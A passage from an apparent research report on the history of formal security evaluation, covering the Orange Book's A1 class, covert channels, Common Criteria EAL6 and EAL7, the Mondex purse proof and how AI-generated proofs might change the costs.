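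For A1, the vendor had to begin with a mathematical model of its security policy and prove that the rules were consistent and sufficient to support that policy. In the Bell–LaPadula model, the main argument is an induction. If the system starts in a secure state *z*₀, and every operation *f* leads from a secure state to another secure state, the system can never reach an insecure one:

Secure(z₀), and Secure(z) ⇒ Secure(f(z)) for every z and f.

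The vendor then wrote a formal top-level specification, which describes in mathematical notation what each function of the trusted computing base does, including its error messages. For example, it might specify that opening a file succeeds only if the user's clearance covers the file, and otherwise returns an error and changes nothing else.

The design proof came next and showed that the specification obeyed the model. Specialists used one of three software tools the Center had endorsed. The Department of Defense required formal techniques where tools existed and accepted informal arguments elsewhere. It asked only for evidence in line with the state of the art of the particular tool, so the requirement was about as strict as the tools allowed. The EU's Code of Practice for AI also relies on the phrase "state-of-the-art", but Orange Book evaluators could tell from an approved tool what kind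 of evidence to expect.

SCOMP, which in 1985 became the first system to earn an A1 rating, needed this flexibility. The tools were slow and hard to use, and they could not fully process a complex specification, so people did many parts of the analysis by hand.

The proof covered only the specification, so the vendor also had to show that the program matched it. The Orange Book required only an informal argument for this step. People went through the specification and identified the code that carried out each part. They also had to describe any internal code that the specification left out.

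Evaluators then tested the real product. An A1 team needed at least three people, two of them with master's degrees in computer science or the equivalent. Over three to six months, they reran the vendor's tests and carried out at least 25 attacks of their own, and each person spent at least 50 hours at the machine. To pass, the system could have no design flaws and only a few correctable coding flaws, and there had to be "reasonable confidence that few remain". The evaluators could count attacks and hours, but they had to use their own judgment to decide how much confidence was reasonable.

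Finally, the vendor had to show that customers would receive exactly the version it had approved. It needed procedures to protect the master copy and to let each site check its own copy against the master. Otherwise an enemy could have altered a copy of the proven system on its way to the customer.

Earning an A1 rating could take years of work. The System Development Corporation began developing Blacker, a set of devices for securing a US military network, in 1984. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. On an earlier network project, the company's mathematicians and programmers had worked separately. The programmers kept changing the code, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from it, although the specification was supposed to guide the code.

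For Blacker, the company taught its programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians check the design documents and code, which uncovered problems early. The team wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it found a workable level of detail. The design proof left out Blacker's cryptographic functions. The developers had no earlier example to follow and decided that proving these functions was beyond both the A1 requirements and the state of the art.

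### Was a design proof worth having?

Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the best-known automatic theorem provers, thought A1 gave a false impression. In 1985 they wrote that a program deserves no trust until someone has shown that it implements its verified design. They most distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification. They called this practice a "travesty of mathematical proof", and said its defenders had argued that the government at least got better documentation.

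Peter Neumann, who had worked on the Provably Secure Operating System, defended design proof in a 1994 interview. He thought its immediate benefit was that it could expose a bad design. He considered proving a whole system unrealistic, because the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time the proof was finished. He also considered a code proof worthless if the specification was wrong.

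The two sides had different uses for the proof in mind. Neumann's argument works well for developers, who can fix flaws they find while doing the proof, and Blacker is evidence for it. But a buyer needs to know about the installed program, and only an informal comparison connected that program to the proof. Boyer and Moore were right that this was the weak point. If the specification and the code no longer matched, as happened on the System Development Corporation's earlier project, a correct proof would have been weak evidence about the product.

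A proof also depends on the model's definition of security. In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described a system that answers every request by reducing all classifications to the lowest level. Anyone could then read anything, but he argued that the Bell–LaPadula theorem still held for it. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, security experts disagreed about whether this refuted the model.

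### A leak through a file lock

Even a system that follows both access rules can leak information through a covert channel, a way of sending it that the rules do not cover. File locks are one example. Most shared computers prevent one program from changing a file while another is reading it.

Suppose a Trojan horse with top-secret clearance has a partner program with no clearance. Both may read a certain unclassified file, but only the partner may write to it. They divide time into short intervals. To send a 1, the Trojan horse keeps the file open for reading during the interval, and to send a 0 it leaves the file alone. The partner tries to write to the file in each interval and records a 1 if the system refuses or a 0 if the write succeeds. In this way, the partner can reconstruct a top-secret document without opening it.

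Engineers could close some of these channels by giving each program its own apparent copy of a shared resource, but this often slowed the computer badly for honest users. Removing every channel proved infeasible. A 1976 result added a theoretical obstacle by showing that no algorithm can decide for every possible protection system whether it is safe.

The Department of Defense therefore set guidelines for how fast a channel might leak. It called any rate above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should also be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

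The time a leak takes is the number of bits divided by the rate. A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 16,000 bits, while a key for the US government's standard encryption method of the time had 56 bits.

| Rate | One page of text | One encryption key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | about half a second |
| 1 bit per second | about 4 hours 27 minutes | 56 seconds |
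| 1 bit in 10 seconds | about 44 hours 27 minutes | 9 minutes 20 seconds |

The guidelines protected long documents reasonably well but did very little to protect short secrets. A channel just below the "acceptable" limit could leak an encryption key in about a minute, and that key might decrypt thousands of pages. The Department had based its figures on the speed of terminals and the cost of closing slow channels, without considering how valuable each bit might be.

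Still, the guidelines turned an impossible demand into one evaluators could work with. From B2 upwards, vendors had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the top speed of each one they found. For A1, they also had to use formal methods in the search and justify every channel they left open. But evaluators had no test for whether the search was complete, and the figures left out any channel that nobody found.

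### What evaluators made of the wording

Much of the trouble came from requirements that sounded simple. For example, C2 systems had to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs. Vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether these included the channels that running programs use to exchange messages. Schaefer admits that the people who wrote the book often disagreed too when evaluators asked them what a term meant.

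The Center responded by treating its decisions as something like case law. Each interpretation went through several rounds of drafting and comment, which could take from weeks to years, while the vendor waited to learn whether its design was acceptable. The decisions also tended to add new requirements, which people at the Center called "criteria creep".

Examples might have helped, but the Orange Book dropped them after its first public draft. Some of them would have failed anyway. One of the four A1 candidates, a secure version of an IBM system, could not distinguish between users within the same virtual machine. Schaefer says it would have received a D, despite its advanced design.

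IBM's RACF, which was an example for C2, received only a C1. According to Schaefer, this was because customers could switch off its record of users' actions. Lipner remembers a different reason, that new files might contain data from deleted ones. He notes that the available documents do not settle the question.

The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but Lipner writes that by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on it because they said they could not understand the products otherwise. He says vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

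This paperwork is one of the signs of box-ticking, but it appeared in classes whose requirements were mostly well within the state of the art. Vague wording and evaluators' unfamiliarity with the products probably did more to create it than any requirement that nobody could verify. Class A1 had required extensive formal documents from the start, and the Blacker team used them to find mistakes.

The problem in A1 evaluations was instead knowing when to stop. Schaefer recalls intervening in one because the evaluators had too little guidance to decide whether they had checked enough. Meanwhile, the vendor had to start earning money from the product or disband its development team.

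## Did the Orange Book's top class produce tools, products and buyers?

Class A1 led to very few products, and few customers bought them. The software tools for writing the proofs had a longer influence, but researchers had built them, largely with government money, before the Orange Book came out.

The evaluation programme aimed to make trusted commercial products widely available to the government and to advance the state of the art in security (Chokhani, 1992). The National Computer Security Center evaluated products for free, but manufacturers paid to develop them and took the risk that nobody would buy them.

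### Four evaluations out of 76

Lipner gives yearly figures for 1984 to 1998, which add up as follows:

| Class | Completed evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1% |
| C2 | 32 | 42% |
| B1 | 28 | 37% |
| B2 | 6 | 8% |
| B3 | 5 | 7% |
| A1 | 4 | 5% |
| Total | 76 | 100% |

Lipner's figures are for evaluations rather than products, so a product is counted again if its vendor came back with a new version. He warns that these repeats make the growth in B1 look larger than it was. Two of the six B2 evaluations were of the same system, Secure Xenix. The A1 figure may also include repeats, so there were at most four A1 products in fifteen years.

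The Center had expected vendors to start at C2, add classification labels to reach B1, and then go on to the higher classes, where the interesting work was. Its staff therefore called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". But 79% of the evaluations were at C2 or B1. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, followed products through the Orange Book and its successors from 1984 to 2006 and found that very few ever changed level.

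The table misses some work that A1 inspired. Secure Computing, where Smith was an engineer, built a secure system called LOCK and used it for the Standard Mail Guard, a machine that passed email between classified and less classified networks. The team completed its proofs and tests, and the NSA adopted the machine, but the machine never finished an A1 evaluation. The company had expected the NSA to pay for the evaluation, but the NSA had no arrangements for doing so. Smith heard that military command centres were still using the machine in about 2007.

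### Why so few people bought them

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of SCOMP, the first A1 system, and never broke even on it, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. When the company redesigned SCOMP for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would attract at most 5% more customers than a B3 rating, so Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

Because A1 differs from B3 only in assurance, the 5% is a rough measure of how much customers cared about the proof and the other extra evidence. If the new version had sold about as well as the old one, the A1 rating would have added one or two sales. The 5% was only a forecast, but Honeywell trusted it enough to act on it.

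Digital Equipment Corporation got further before giving up. It began planning a secure operating system for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984. The developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network. They did not start full field tests with customers until late 1989, by which time the VAX model it was designed for was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, they had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers. Customers were also moving from shared computers to individual workstations.

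The field tests went well, and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, although they had never finished the formal specification. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because he did not think it would ever pay for itself. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers.

Export controls were part of the reason. The State Department's rules for B3 and A1 operating systems were so strict that Digital expected to lose customers even in closely allied NATO countries. The government was encouraging companies to build these systems, but it restricted exports because it worried that foreign adversaries would use them to keep out American intelligence agencies.

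The government was also an unreliable customer. Agencies often implied in their requests for bids that they needed strong security, then weakened or waived the requirement when they saw cheaper and more modern alternatives. Schaefer recalls a procurement officer who refused to let the Air Force require a B2 operating system because only one product, Multics, could qualify, making the requirement anticompetitive. Many other contracts asked for A1 when all the users had clearance for nearly everything on the machine and B1 would have been enough. The Center's staff had to talk these customers into buying something less secure. They could not persuade the Center's own director or most of its office chiefs to use any of the products it had approved.

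Private companies had less reason to buy. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their data than about leaks, and they did not use military classifications. The primer *MLS Introduction* points out that most businesses can recover from a leaked secret by paying for the damage, which limits what they will spend on preventing leaks. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) observed that many vendors and customers did not think high assurance was worth having.

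Because sales were low, each copy had to cover a larger share of the development cost, which made the products even harder to sell. LOCK's trusted computing base, for example, took 211,000 hours of work, or about 105 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

But these sales figures reflect more than demand for proof. Every class from B1 upwards also required the compulsory access rules of the Bell–LaPadula model, which many customers disliked. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a military email system based on the model and found it almost unusable. A customer who rejected an A1 system may have objected to its features, price or age rather than the proof. Honeywell's 5% is the only figure here that comes close to separating the effect of assurance from these other factors.

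### "C2 by '92"

The government did create a market for C2. In 1987, a national policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the Center promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and another 20 by 1998. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so agencies could hardly buy a commercial operating system that had not been evaluated for C2.

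Vendors were slower than the slogan suggested. Of the 76 evaluations in all classes, 28 came in 1994 and 1995, the two busiest years. Still, a purchasing rule seems to have worked when vendors could meet it by modifying products they already sold. Lipner considers it an open question whether they would have added the same features anyway.

No comparable rule required agencies to buy A1 products, so vendors never had firm demand, and we can't tell whether it would have made those products viable. After the emphasis shifted to C2, no company started a new project aimed at B2 or above.

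### The tools came first

The Center endorsed three sets of software tools for A1 proofs: Gypsy, the Hierarchical Development Methodology (HDM) and the Formal Development Methodology (FDM).

Donald Good's group at the University of Texas developed Gypsy. *Mechanical Proofs about Computer Programs* (Good, 1984) describes it as an environment for developing software together with mathematical proofs about its behaviour. A programmer writes both the program and a specification, and Gypsy turns them into logical formulas. If someone can prove all the formulas, the program always meets its specification.

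For example, suppose a program should return a number *r* that is at least as large as each of two inputs, *x* and *y*. The program returns *x* if x ≥ y, and *y* otherwise. The tool then needs proofs of two statements:

if x ≥ y, then x ≥ x and x ≥ y

if x < y, then y ≥ x and y ≥ y.

Both formulas are obviously true here, but a security kernel produces far more formulas, and they are much harder to prove. People had to guide the software through many of the proofs.

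SRI International, a research institute in California, developed HDM. Designers using HDM divided a system into layers, each depending only on those below it, and described each layer in a formal language called SPECIAL. One of SRI's tools traced how information could flow between the variables in a specification, which helped to reveal covert channels. Honeywell used HDM to verify SCOMP's kernel.

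The System Development Corporation built FDM and used it on Blacker. FDM's users wrote down conditions that should always hold and proved that no operation could break them.

All three tools are older than the Orange Book, which appeared in August 1983. HDM grew out of SRI's Provably Secure Operating System project, which began in 1973, and EDP Analyzer (1979) listed it among that project's main results. *Verifying Security* (Cheheyl, Gasser and colleagues, 1981) compared HDM, FDM, Gypsy and a fourth tool, AFFIRM, as ways to prove the security of an operating system's design.

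Researchers may have done some of the later work partly because they saw the requirement coming, as a supporter of technology-forcing rules could argue, but that cannot explain work that began in 1973. Nibaldi published her criteria in 1979. In 1980 Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official preparing the evaluation programme, said that verification was the only technology development he had made a primary activity. But Walker was also funding that research, so we cannot tell how much researchers were responding to the future requirement and how much to his money.

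MacKenzie and Pottinger give no total for what the government spent on the tools, so there is no way to calculate the share spent before 1983. A funding cut in 1976 is more informative. The Air Force's computer security programme suddenly lost its money that year, and a plan to rebuild Multics around a security kernel ended at an early design stage. The Orange Book requirement did not yet exist, so it can't explain why the work stopped. The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* also credits US military funding for the huge amount of research on multilevel secure systems.

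The requirement spread the use of proof less than its drafters had hoped. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, design proof was no more common in practice in the mid-1990s than in the mid-1980s.

Endorsement may even have slowed the tools' development. Their developers had to do a lot of work to convert them to run on the Center's Multics computer, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. The endorsed tools also became subject to export controls, and US law eventually treated some theorem provers as auxiliary military equipment. Walker complained that the Center had used up everyone's energy, and that "without actually advancing the technology at all, they basically submerged it".

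People did learn how to use the tools by working on A1 projects. Most earlier research had dealt with kernels, but SCOMP also had trusted programs outside its kernel, and its developers had to work out how to verify them. *Trusted software verification* describes what they learned. The System Development Corporation also improved FDM while working on Blacker. The A1 requirement contributed more to these gains than to the invention of the tools, because the companies were trying to earn A1 ratings.

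### What grew out of the research

In the early 1980s, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI proposed a new definition of security called noninterference. It asks whether anything a secret user does can change what an uncleared user sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from both users, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the secret user's commands. The system is secure if

view(w) = view(purge(w)) for every w,

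where "view" means everything the uncleared user can observe. The file-lock channel fails this test, because removing the Trojan horse's commands changes whether its partner can write to the file.

The Bell–LaPadula model needs a separate search for covert channels, whereas noninterference treats them as violations from the start. LOCK was the first real system to use noninterference. Critics complained that it was even more restrictive than Bell–LaPadula, which worsened the conflict between security and usefulness.

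Research on provers also spread beyond military security, as supporters of forcing would hope. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore's theorem prover, which SRI used in its early security work, led to ACL2, which chip makers have used to check processor designs. SRI followed HDM with an enhanced version and later with a prover called PVS. But this research began in the 1970s, before the Orange Book, so it is better evidence for funding research than for requiring the result.

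### Did A1 work?

Lipner concludes that, for the Orange Book as a whole, "the negatives appear to outweigh the positives". He credits it with making vendors pay attention to security and with starting a process that led to international cooperation. But he thinks it drew researchers into blind alleys, including formal models of the compulsory access rules, and required features that customers did not value. Lipner is not a neutral observer, since he had cancelled one of the most ambitious A1 projects, but the evaluation counts and Honeywell's sales support what he says about demand.

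Roger Schell thinks much better of A1. At a 2013 panel with Smith, Schell said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and gave Blacker and Multics as examples. Schell and some NSA veterans said that one Multics system at the agency had run for 20 years without any patches. But Smith had used Multics systems that people fixed over the years.

The story about the unpatched system is weak evidence. Nobody at the panel showed that it had remained secure, and a successful spy would have tried not to leave traces. Multics was also rated only B2, so even a perfect security record would not show that A1's proofs were worthwhile.

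Schell also told Smith that LOCK's figures were very different from those of other A1 projects, and concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith disagreed, and noted that Schell had no documents to support his claim. If every disappointing project counts as an improper use of A1, no result could count against A1. Schell had a professional interest too. The Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Roger R. Schell* (2012) introduces him as an authority on high-assurance security and the president of a company, Aesec.

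Schaefer is closer to Schell on the technology. Writing about twenty years after the Orange Book, he complained that hardly any commercial system in use offered protection equal to Multics or to GEMSOS, an A1 product for networks. He blamed the Center as well as buyers, arguing that its slow, overcautious evaluations drove vendors away because they could not predict what a rating would cost or how long it would take.

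The sales figures help to settle whether A1 succeeded commercially, but they say little about whether A1 systems were harder to break into. There were too few of them to find out. Suppose 30 SCOMPs had each run for ten years without a break-in. By the rule for failure-free tests, 300 machine-years without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below

3 ÷ 300 = 1 break-in per 100 machine-years.

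Even this assumes that the owners would have noticed every break-in and that attackers had tried equally hard throughout.

According to Smith's records from LOCK, comparing the specifications, designs and code often revealed flaws, which the team then fixed. But in his count of all the flaws found in the Standard Mail Guard over 90 days, testers had found far more than the formal assurance team. He compares proof to a drug-sniffing dog, which finds only what it has been trained to look for.

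The count shows that a system with a proven security design can still have many flaws. But it includes flaws of every kind, and a wrongly formatted message counts the same as a leak of secret data, so it doesn't show that testing was better at finding serious security holes.

In 1991, the National Research Council recommended that an independent team review a product's design early, while changes were still cheap. The product would then go on sale, and reports from real use would guide improvements to the code. Early customers would get less protection, as the Council admitted, but vendors would no longer have to wait years to sell a finished product. The Council based its proposed baseline on the Orange Book's C2 and B1 classes rather than A1.

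### Would cheap proofs change the result?

In 2009, researchers at NICTA, a government-funded institute in Australia, completed a code proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. This was the kind of proof that the Orange Book's authors had considered out of reach. It took about 20 person-years, including the work on tools, which comes to

8,700 ÷ (20 × 250) ≈ 1.7 lines per working day.

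The 1987 estimate for Gypsy was 2 to 6 lines. The seL4 proof was more demanding, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but proving code clearly still took a great deal of work. The seL4 team used Isabelle, a prover that came from universities in Cambridge and Munich and does not descend from any of the Center's three endorsed tools.

AI models can now write long formal proofs, and a small program can check every step, so the evaluator does not have to trust the model. This could remove the shortage of specialists that held back code proof in the 1980s. A model could also update the proof for each new version of a product, which weakens Peter Neumann's objection that vendors would be several versions ahead by the time anyone finished a proof.

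A 5% larger market does not justify years of specialist work on proofs, but it could justify a few weeks of computing, so easier proofs might have changed Honeywell's decision. They would probably not have saved Digital's project, which suffered from export controls, old hardware and missing network support.

How much a vendor saves depends on how much of the total effort goes into proof. If that share is *f*, and AI makes proof *k* times cheaper, the remaining cost is

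(1 − f) + f/k

of the original. Suppose proof had taken a third of LOCK's 211,000 hours. Even if it had cost nothing, about 141,000 hours of other work would have remained, or 70 person-years. AI can take over much of the programming, testing and documentation too, so the real saving could be larger. But somebody would still have to decide what the system should guarantee and check that the specification says so.

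Neumann's warning that a wrong specification makes a proof worthless still applies. The specification in the Gypsy example above required the result to be at least as large as both inputs, but not to be one of them. A program that always returned x² + y² + 1 would satisfy it, and the checker would accept the proof. An AI model that writes both the program and the specification could make this mistake without anyone noticing, so people need to read the specification even if they never read the proof.

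A proof also covers only what its mathematical model includes. Researchers later proved a form of noninterference for seL4, but the proof does not cover timing channels, in which a program leaks information by changing how long something takes. To include these channels, the researchers would need an accurate model of the hardware's timing.

Smith says that many properties that matter in practical systems have no formal statement, and warns that developers who concentrate on what they can prove may end up with something unusable. In an AI standard, the limit on data leaving a weight enclave is a good candidate for proof. Engineers can define the connection, the period and the maximum number of bits, and then prove that the code controlling the connection never lets more data through, provided that the hardware behaves as they assume. They could not prove that a model never helps anyone to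 build a biological weapon, because nobody has a mathematical definition of help that covers every possible conversation.

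## How were the highest Common Criteria levels used and audited?

The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s, have seven assurance levels. The governments behind them took more than twenty years to agree on detailed instructions for examining the mathematical parts of level six and still have almost none for the mathematical parts of level seven. Even so, vendors earned roughly 200 level-six certificates between 2019 and 2024, mostly for smart-card chips.

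### How the scheme works

A vendor who wants a certificate writes a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and the claims that evaluators will check. Vendors of common products usually start from a protection profile, a template for one type of product, such as firewalls or passport chips. An accredited laboratory then checks the product against its security target, and a national authority issues the certificate. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

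A security target contains two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements state what the product must do, such as a firewall dropping any traffic that its rules do not allow. Assurance requirements state how the vendor must develop and document the product, and how thoroughly the laboratory must examine it. The Orange Book combined the two in each rating, so customers who wanted A1's proof also had to take its compulsory access rules. The Common Criteria separates them, so a vendor can claim the highest assurance for a product that does almost nothing.

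The Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) are ready-made packages of assurance requirements, as ISO (2022) describes them in its edition of the standard.

| Level | Official name | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators check that the product works as documented |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design and the vendor's own test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests and some control over how the vendor develops the product |
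| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A detailed design and some study of the source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in a notation with fixed rules, such as state diagrams, and resistance to fairly capable attackers |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy, a link from the design to all the security code, and resistance to highly capable attackers |
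| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and design, with a proof that they agree; evaluators repeat all the vendor's tests |

A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means that the vendor added requirements from outside the package.

Like the Orange Book's class A1, EAL7 requires a proof about the design but not about the code. Janovsky and colleagues cite earlier research on this gap, which has persisted even though proofs about code have become much more practical.

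A buyer learns little from the level without reading the security target. Janovsky and colleagues mention a 2004 version of Windows that earned EAL4. The evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, which does not hold for most computers on the internet.

### Levels that came before their instructions

The levels specify what evidence a laboratory must collect, and laboratories judge that evidence by following a companion document, the Common Methodology. Its first edition, in 1999, had instructions only for EAL1 to EAL4. The contents lists of the 2017 and 2022 editions of Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* show roughly how much the instructions have developed since then.

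| Requirement | First needed at | Pages in 2017 | Pages in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiformal specification of the product's functions | EAL5 | 7 | 6 |
| Semiformal design, divided into modules | EAL5 | 12 | 10 |
| Link from the design to all the security code | EAL6 | 1 | 3 |
| Formal security model | EAL6 | 1 | 7 |
| Complete semiformal design | EAL6 | Less than 1 | 8 |
| Formal specification of the product's functions | EAL7 | 1 | Less than 1 |
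| Formal design | EAL7 | 1 | 1 |

Coverage of the formal security model grew from one page to seven. Page counts are a crude measure, but that growth is hard to explain unless the drafters wrote a method where there had been almost none. The formal specification and formal design, which EAL7 adds, still have no such method.

The new instructions came too late for most certificates that vendors already hold. The schemes accepted most kinds of new evaluation under the old version until 30 June 2024, according to the evaluation laboratory atsec (2024).

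In the meantime, national authorities wrote their own instructions. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, has a numbered series of interpretations for its laboratories. AIS 34 is titled "Evaluation methodology for the assurance class EAL5+", and AIS 31 covers physical random number generators, which chips need for making encryption keys. The series also includes European documents on smart cards. So evaluators at the upper levels had a method, but it came from their own government or a few neighbouring ones.

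Other countries do not have to accept the results. Under the international recognition agreement, members treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024). The exception is for products that follow a "collaborative" protection profile, which an international group has written and the agreement's members have endorsed, and even these profiles can only use requirements up to EAL4. For the purposes of the agreement, then, a German EAL6 certificate counts as EAL2 in Japan. (A separate European agreement recognises higher levels for smart cards and a few similar products.)

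The missing instructions can't be the whole explanation for this. Members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4, but lowered the general limit to EAL2 in 2014, although EAL3 and EAL4 had had common instructions for fifteen years by then. Governments apparently also doubted that different laboratories would apply the same general instructions in the same way, so they made an exception for profiles with more specific instructions.

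### Which products reached the top

The Spanish laboratory jtsec collects certificates from the official portal and the national authorities' websites. Its 2019 figures and jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024* give these totals:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 368 | 382 |
| EAL5 | 51 | 75 |
| EAL6 | 27 | 49 |
| EAL7 | 0 | 1 |
| Share at EAL5 to EAL7 | 21% | 33% |

From 2020 to 2024, only six of 1,976 products reached EAL7. This share is approximate because jtsec's 2024 report counts a product more than once if it has certificates at several levels.

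In 2024, France, the Netherlands and Germany issued all 49 certificates at EAL6 and 71 of the 75 at EAL5. Their authorities shared documents and dealt with the same chip makers year after year, so they could evidently manage without globally agreed instructions. The lack of such instructions is unlikely to be the main reason EAL7 is so rare, because EAL6 lacked them too and vendors still used it heavily. The formal specification and proof that EAL7 adds probably put off more vendors.

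Smart-card chips and related devices make up 32.8% of all Common Criteria certificates, compared with 3.9% for operating systems, according to *Common Criteria* on the website of Janovsky and colleagues' sec-certs project. In 2024, 80 products followed a single protection profile for security chips. Issuers of the bank cards and passports that contain these chips have strong reasons to worry about forgery and can insist on a certificate.

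Vendors can also spread the cost over far more copies. A $1 million evaluation adds more than $33,000 to the cost of each machine if the vendor sells 30, about as many as Honeywell sold of the first A1 system. It adds one cent per chip if the vendor sells 100 million.

Chips are also similar enough for laboratories to reuse what they learn. The four manufacturers with the most certificates in 2024 (NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics and Infineon) all make security chips, and together they had 111 certificates, 29% of the total. Researchers have still found serious weaknesses in some of these chips.

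The products at EAL7 are simpler still. The official list for June 2024 includes two data diodes at EAL7+, Fort Fox from the Netherlands and Arbit from Denmark. A data diode lets data into a protected network but not out. A typical design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other, so no signal can physically travel back. An engineer can state the security property in one line and check it against a small circuit. An operating system, by contrast, may have hundreds of functions that can affect one another.

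The certificate covers only this small core. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems says its own EAL7+ certificate applies to the hardware platform. Most networks also need software on both sides of the diode, because ordinary file transfers require a reply, and customers have to judge that software separately.

Fort Fox also shows how little can be learned about a product from its level. Singapore certified the diode at EAL4+ in March 2020, and the Netherlands certified what appears to be the same model at EAL7+ in September 2023. The two certifications differ mainly in how much evidence the evaluators examined.

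A few products with more complicated designs have reached the top levels. ProvenRun describes its ProvenCore as the first operating system to earn EAL7. The company designed this small system for formal proof, and it runs security functions separately from a device's main software. No vendor of an ordinary desktop system has done anything comparable.

### Two hundred pages of proof for an electronic purse

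The Mondex electronic purse shows what a top-level examination involved. In the early 1990s platform seven, then part of Britain's National Westminster Bank, began developing a smart card that held electronic cash. The cards paid each other without contacting a bank, so anyone who broke their security could in effect print money. The company therefore aimed for E6, the top level of ITSEC, a European predecessor of the Common Criteria. E6 corresponds roughly to EAL7.

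*The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* (Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues, 2008) is a joint account by Mondex's evaluators and the people who wrote its proofs. The card had an 8-bit processor and 256 bytes of working memory. A customer could pull it out of the reader mid-payment, so the design had to stay secure wherever a payment stopped.

Like A1, E6 required a proof that the design satisfies a mathematical model of the security policy. In the Mondex policy model, each purse has a balance and a record of money lost in failed payments. A payment of value *v* can do one of three things. It can move *v* from the payer's balance to the payee's, it can move *v* from the payer's balance to the payer's record of losses, or it can do nothing. If *B* is the total of all balances, *L* is the total of all recorded losses, and B′ and L′ are the totals after the payment,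 then

B′ ≤ B, and B′ + L′ = B + L.

The first condition means that nobody can create money, and the second means that all money stays accounted for. If a customer pulls out a card too early, £10 may move into the loss record, where the bank can find and refund it, but no sequence of interruptions may turn £10 into £20.

In 1994, platform seven hired the software company Logica, which found the design easy to formalise but the policy model much harder to write. A very small change to the design would have helped, but other engineers were already building the product, and platform seven thought the change would cost too much.

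Logica's team then got stuck on the proof. In the policy model, a payment succeeds or fails in a single step. On the real cards, it takes several messages, and nobody can tell until late in the exchange whether the money will arrive. The standard proof rules for Z, the team's notation, required matching the two descriptions step by step from the start, which was impossible while the outcome was still open. The team needed "backwards" rules, which let a proof work back from the outcome. Researchers at Oxford had known for some time that the standard rules were incomplete, but had never met a major real system that needed the missing ones. The team wrote an 80-page derivation of new rules and then more than 200 pages of proof, all by hand.

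The work uncovered a flaw in one of the minor protocols, which the team's slides, *Formal refinement in Z*, identify as the logging protocol. The team showed platform seven how the flaw could compromise security, and the company changed the design. According to the slides, the formal work ran ahead of schedule.

The evaluators, John Clark and Jeremy Jacob of the University of York, had almost no precedents. E6 required a proof but did not specify whether it could be done by hand or had to be done with software. Clark and Jacob accepted a hand proof because that was the state of the art, but expected that later evaluators might well insist on software. They checked the proof line by line, using lists of typical errors.

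Clark and Jacob also noticed that vendors could game E6. The standard required formal mathematics only for the policy and the top of the design. A vendor could prove a trivial step between two nearly identical descriptions and do all the difficult work informally. E6 had no rule for how ambitious the proof must be, so they had to decide for themselves. They thought the Mondex proof was easily ambitious enough.

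Mondex became the first product to achieve E6, in 1997 or 1999. Woodcock and colleagues, who give both years, report that nobody found an error in any part of the system that the formal work covered, but that work left out some requirements. For example, *Retrenching the Purse* (Banach, Jeske and colleagues, 2006) points out that a real card can store only a limited number of failed payments, and that the original proofs did not deal properly with a full log.

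In January 2006, computer scientists chose Mondex for a year-long test of how well software could handle such proofs. Eight groups took part, each with its own method. Researchers who checked the proofs by computer found small errors in them and in the theory behind them, although people had written and reviewed every line with great care. The errors don't seem to have affected the card's security, but they suggest that Clark and Jacob were right to expect machine checking to replace review by hand.

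Mondex is better evidence for technology-forcing than anything A1 produced. The team developed the new rules because a certificate depended on them, and other researchers built on the published rules. Woodcock and colleagues write that much of this would not have happened if the team had been free to simplify the problem. However, the theory was already close to what the team needed, and platform seven had its own reason to pay for the proof, since forged money would have ruined its product. Honeywell's customers had no comparable reason to pay for A1.

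### The kernel that the NSA attacked

The United States went furthest with a separation kernel, a small operating system core that divides a computer into compartments and lets data pass between them only through channels the owner has approved. One machine can then handle both secret and unclassified data. The kernel, INTEGRITY-178B from the American company Green Hills Software, was already certified for safety-critical use in aircraft.

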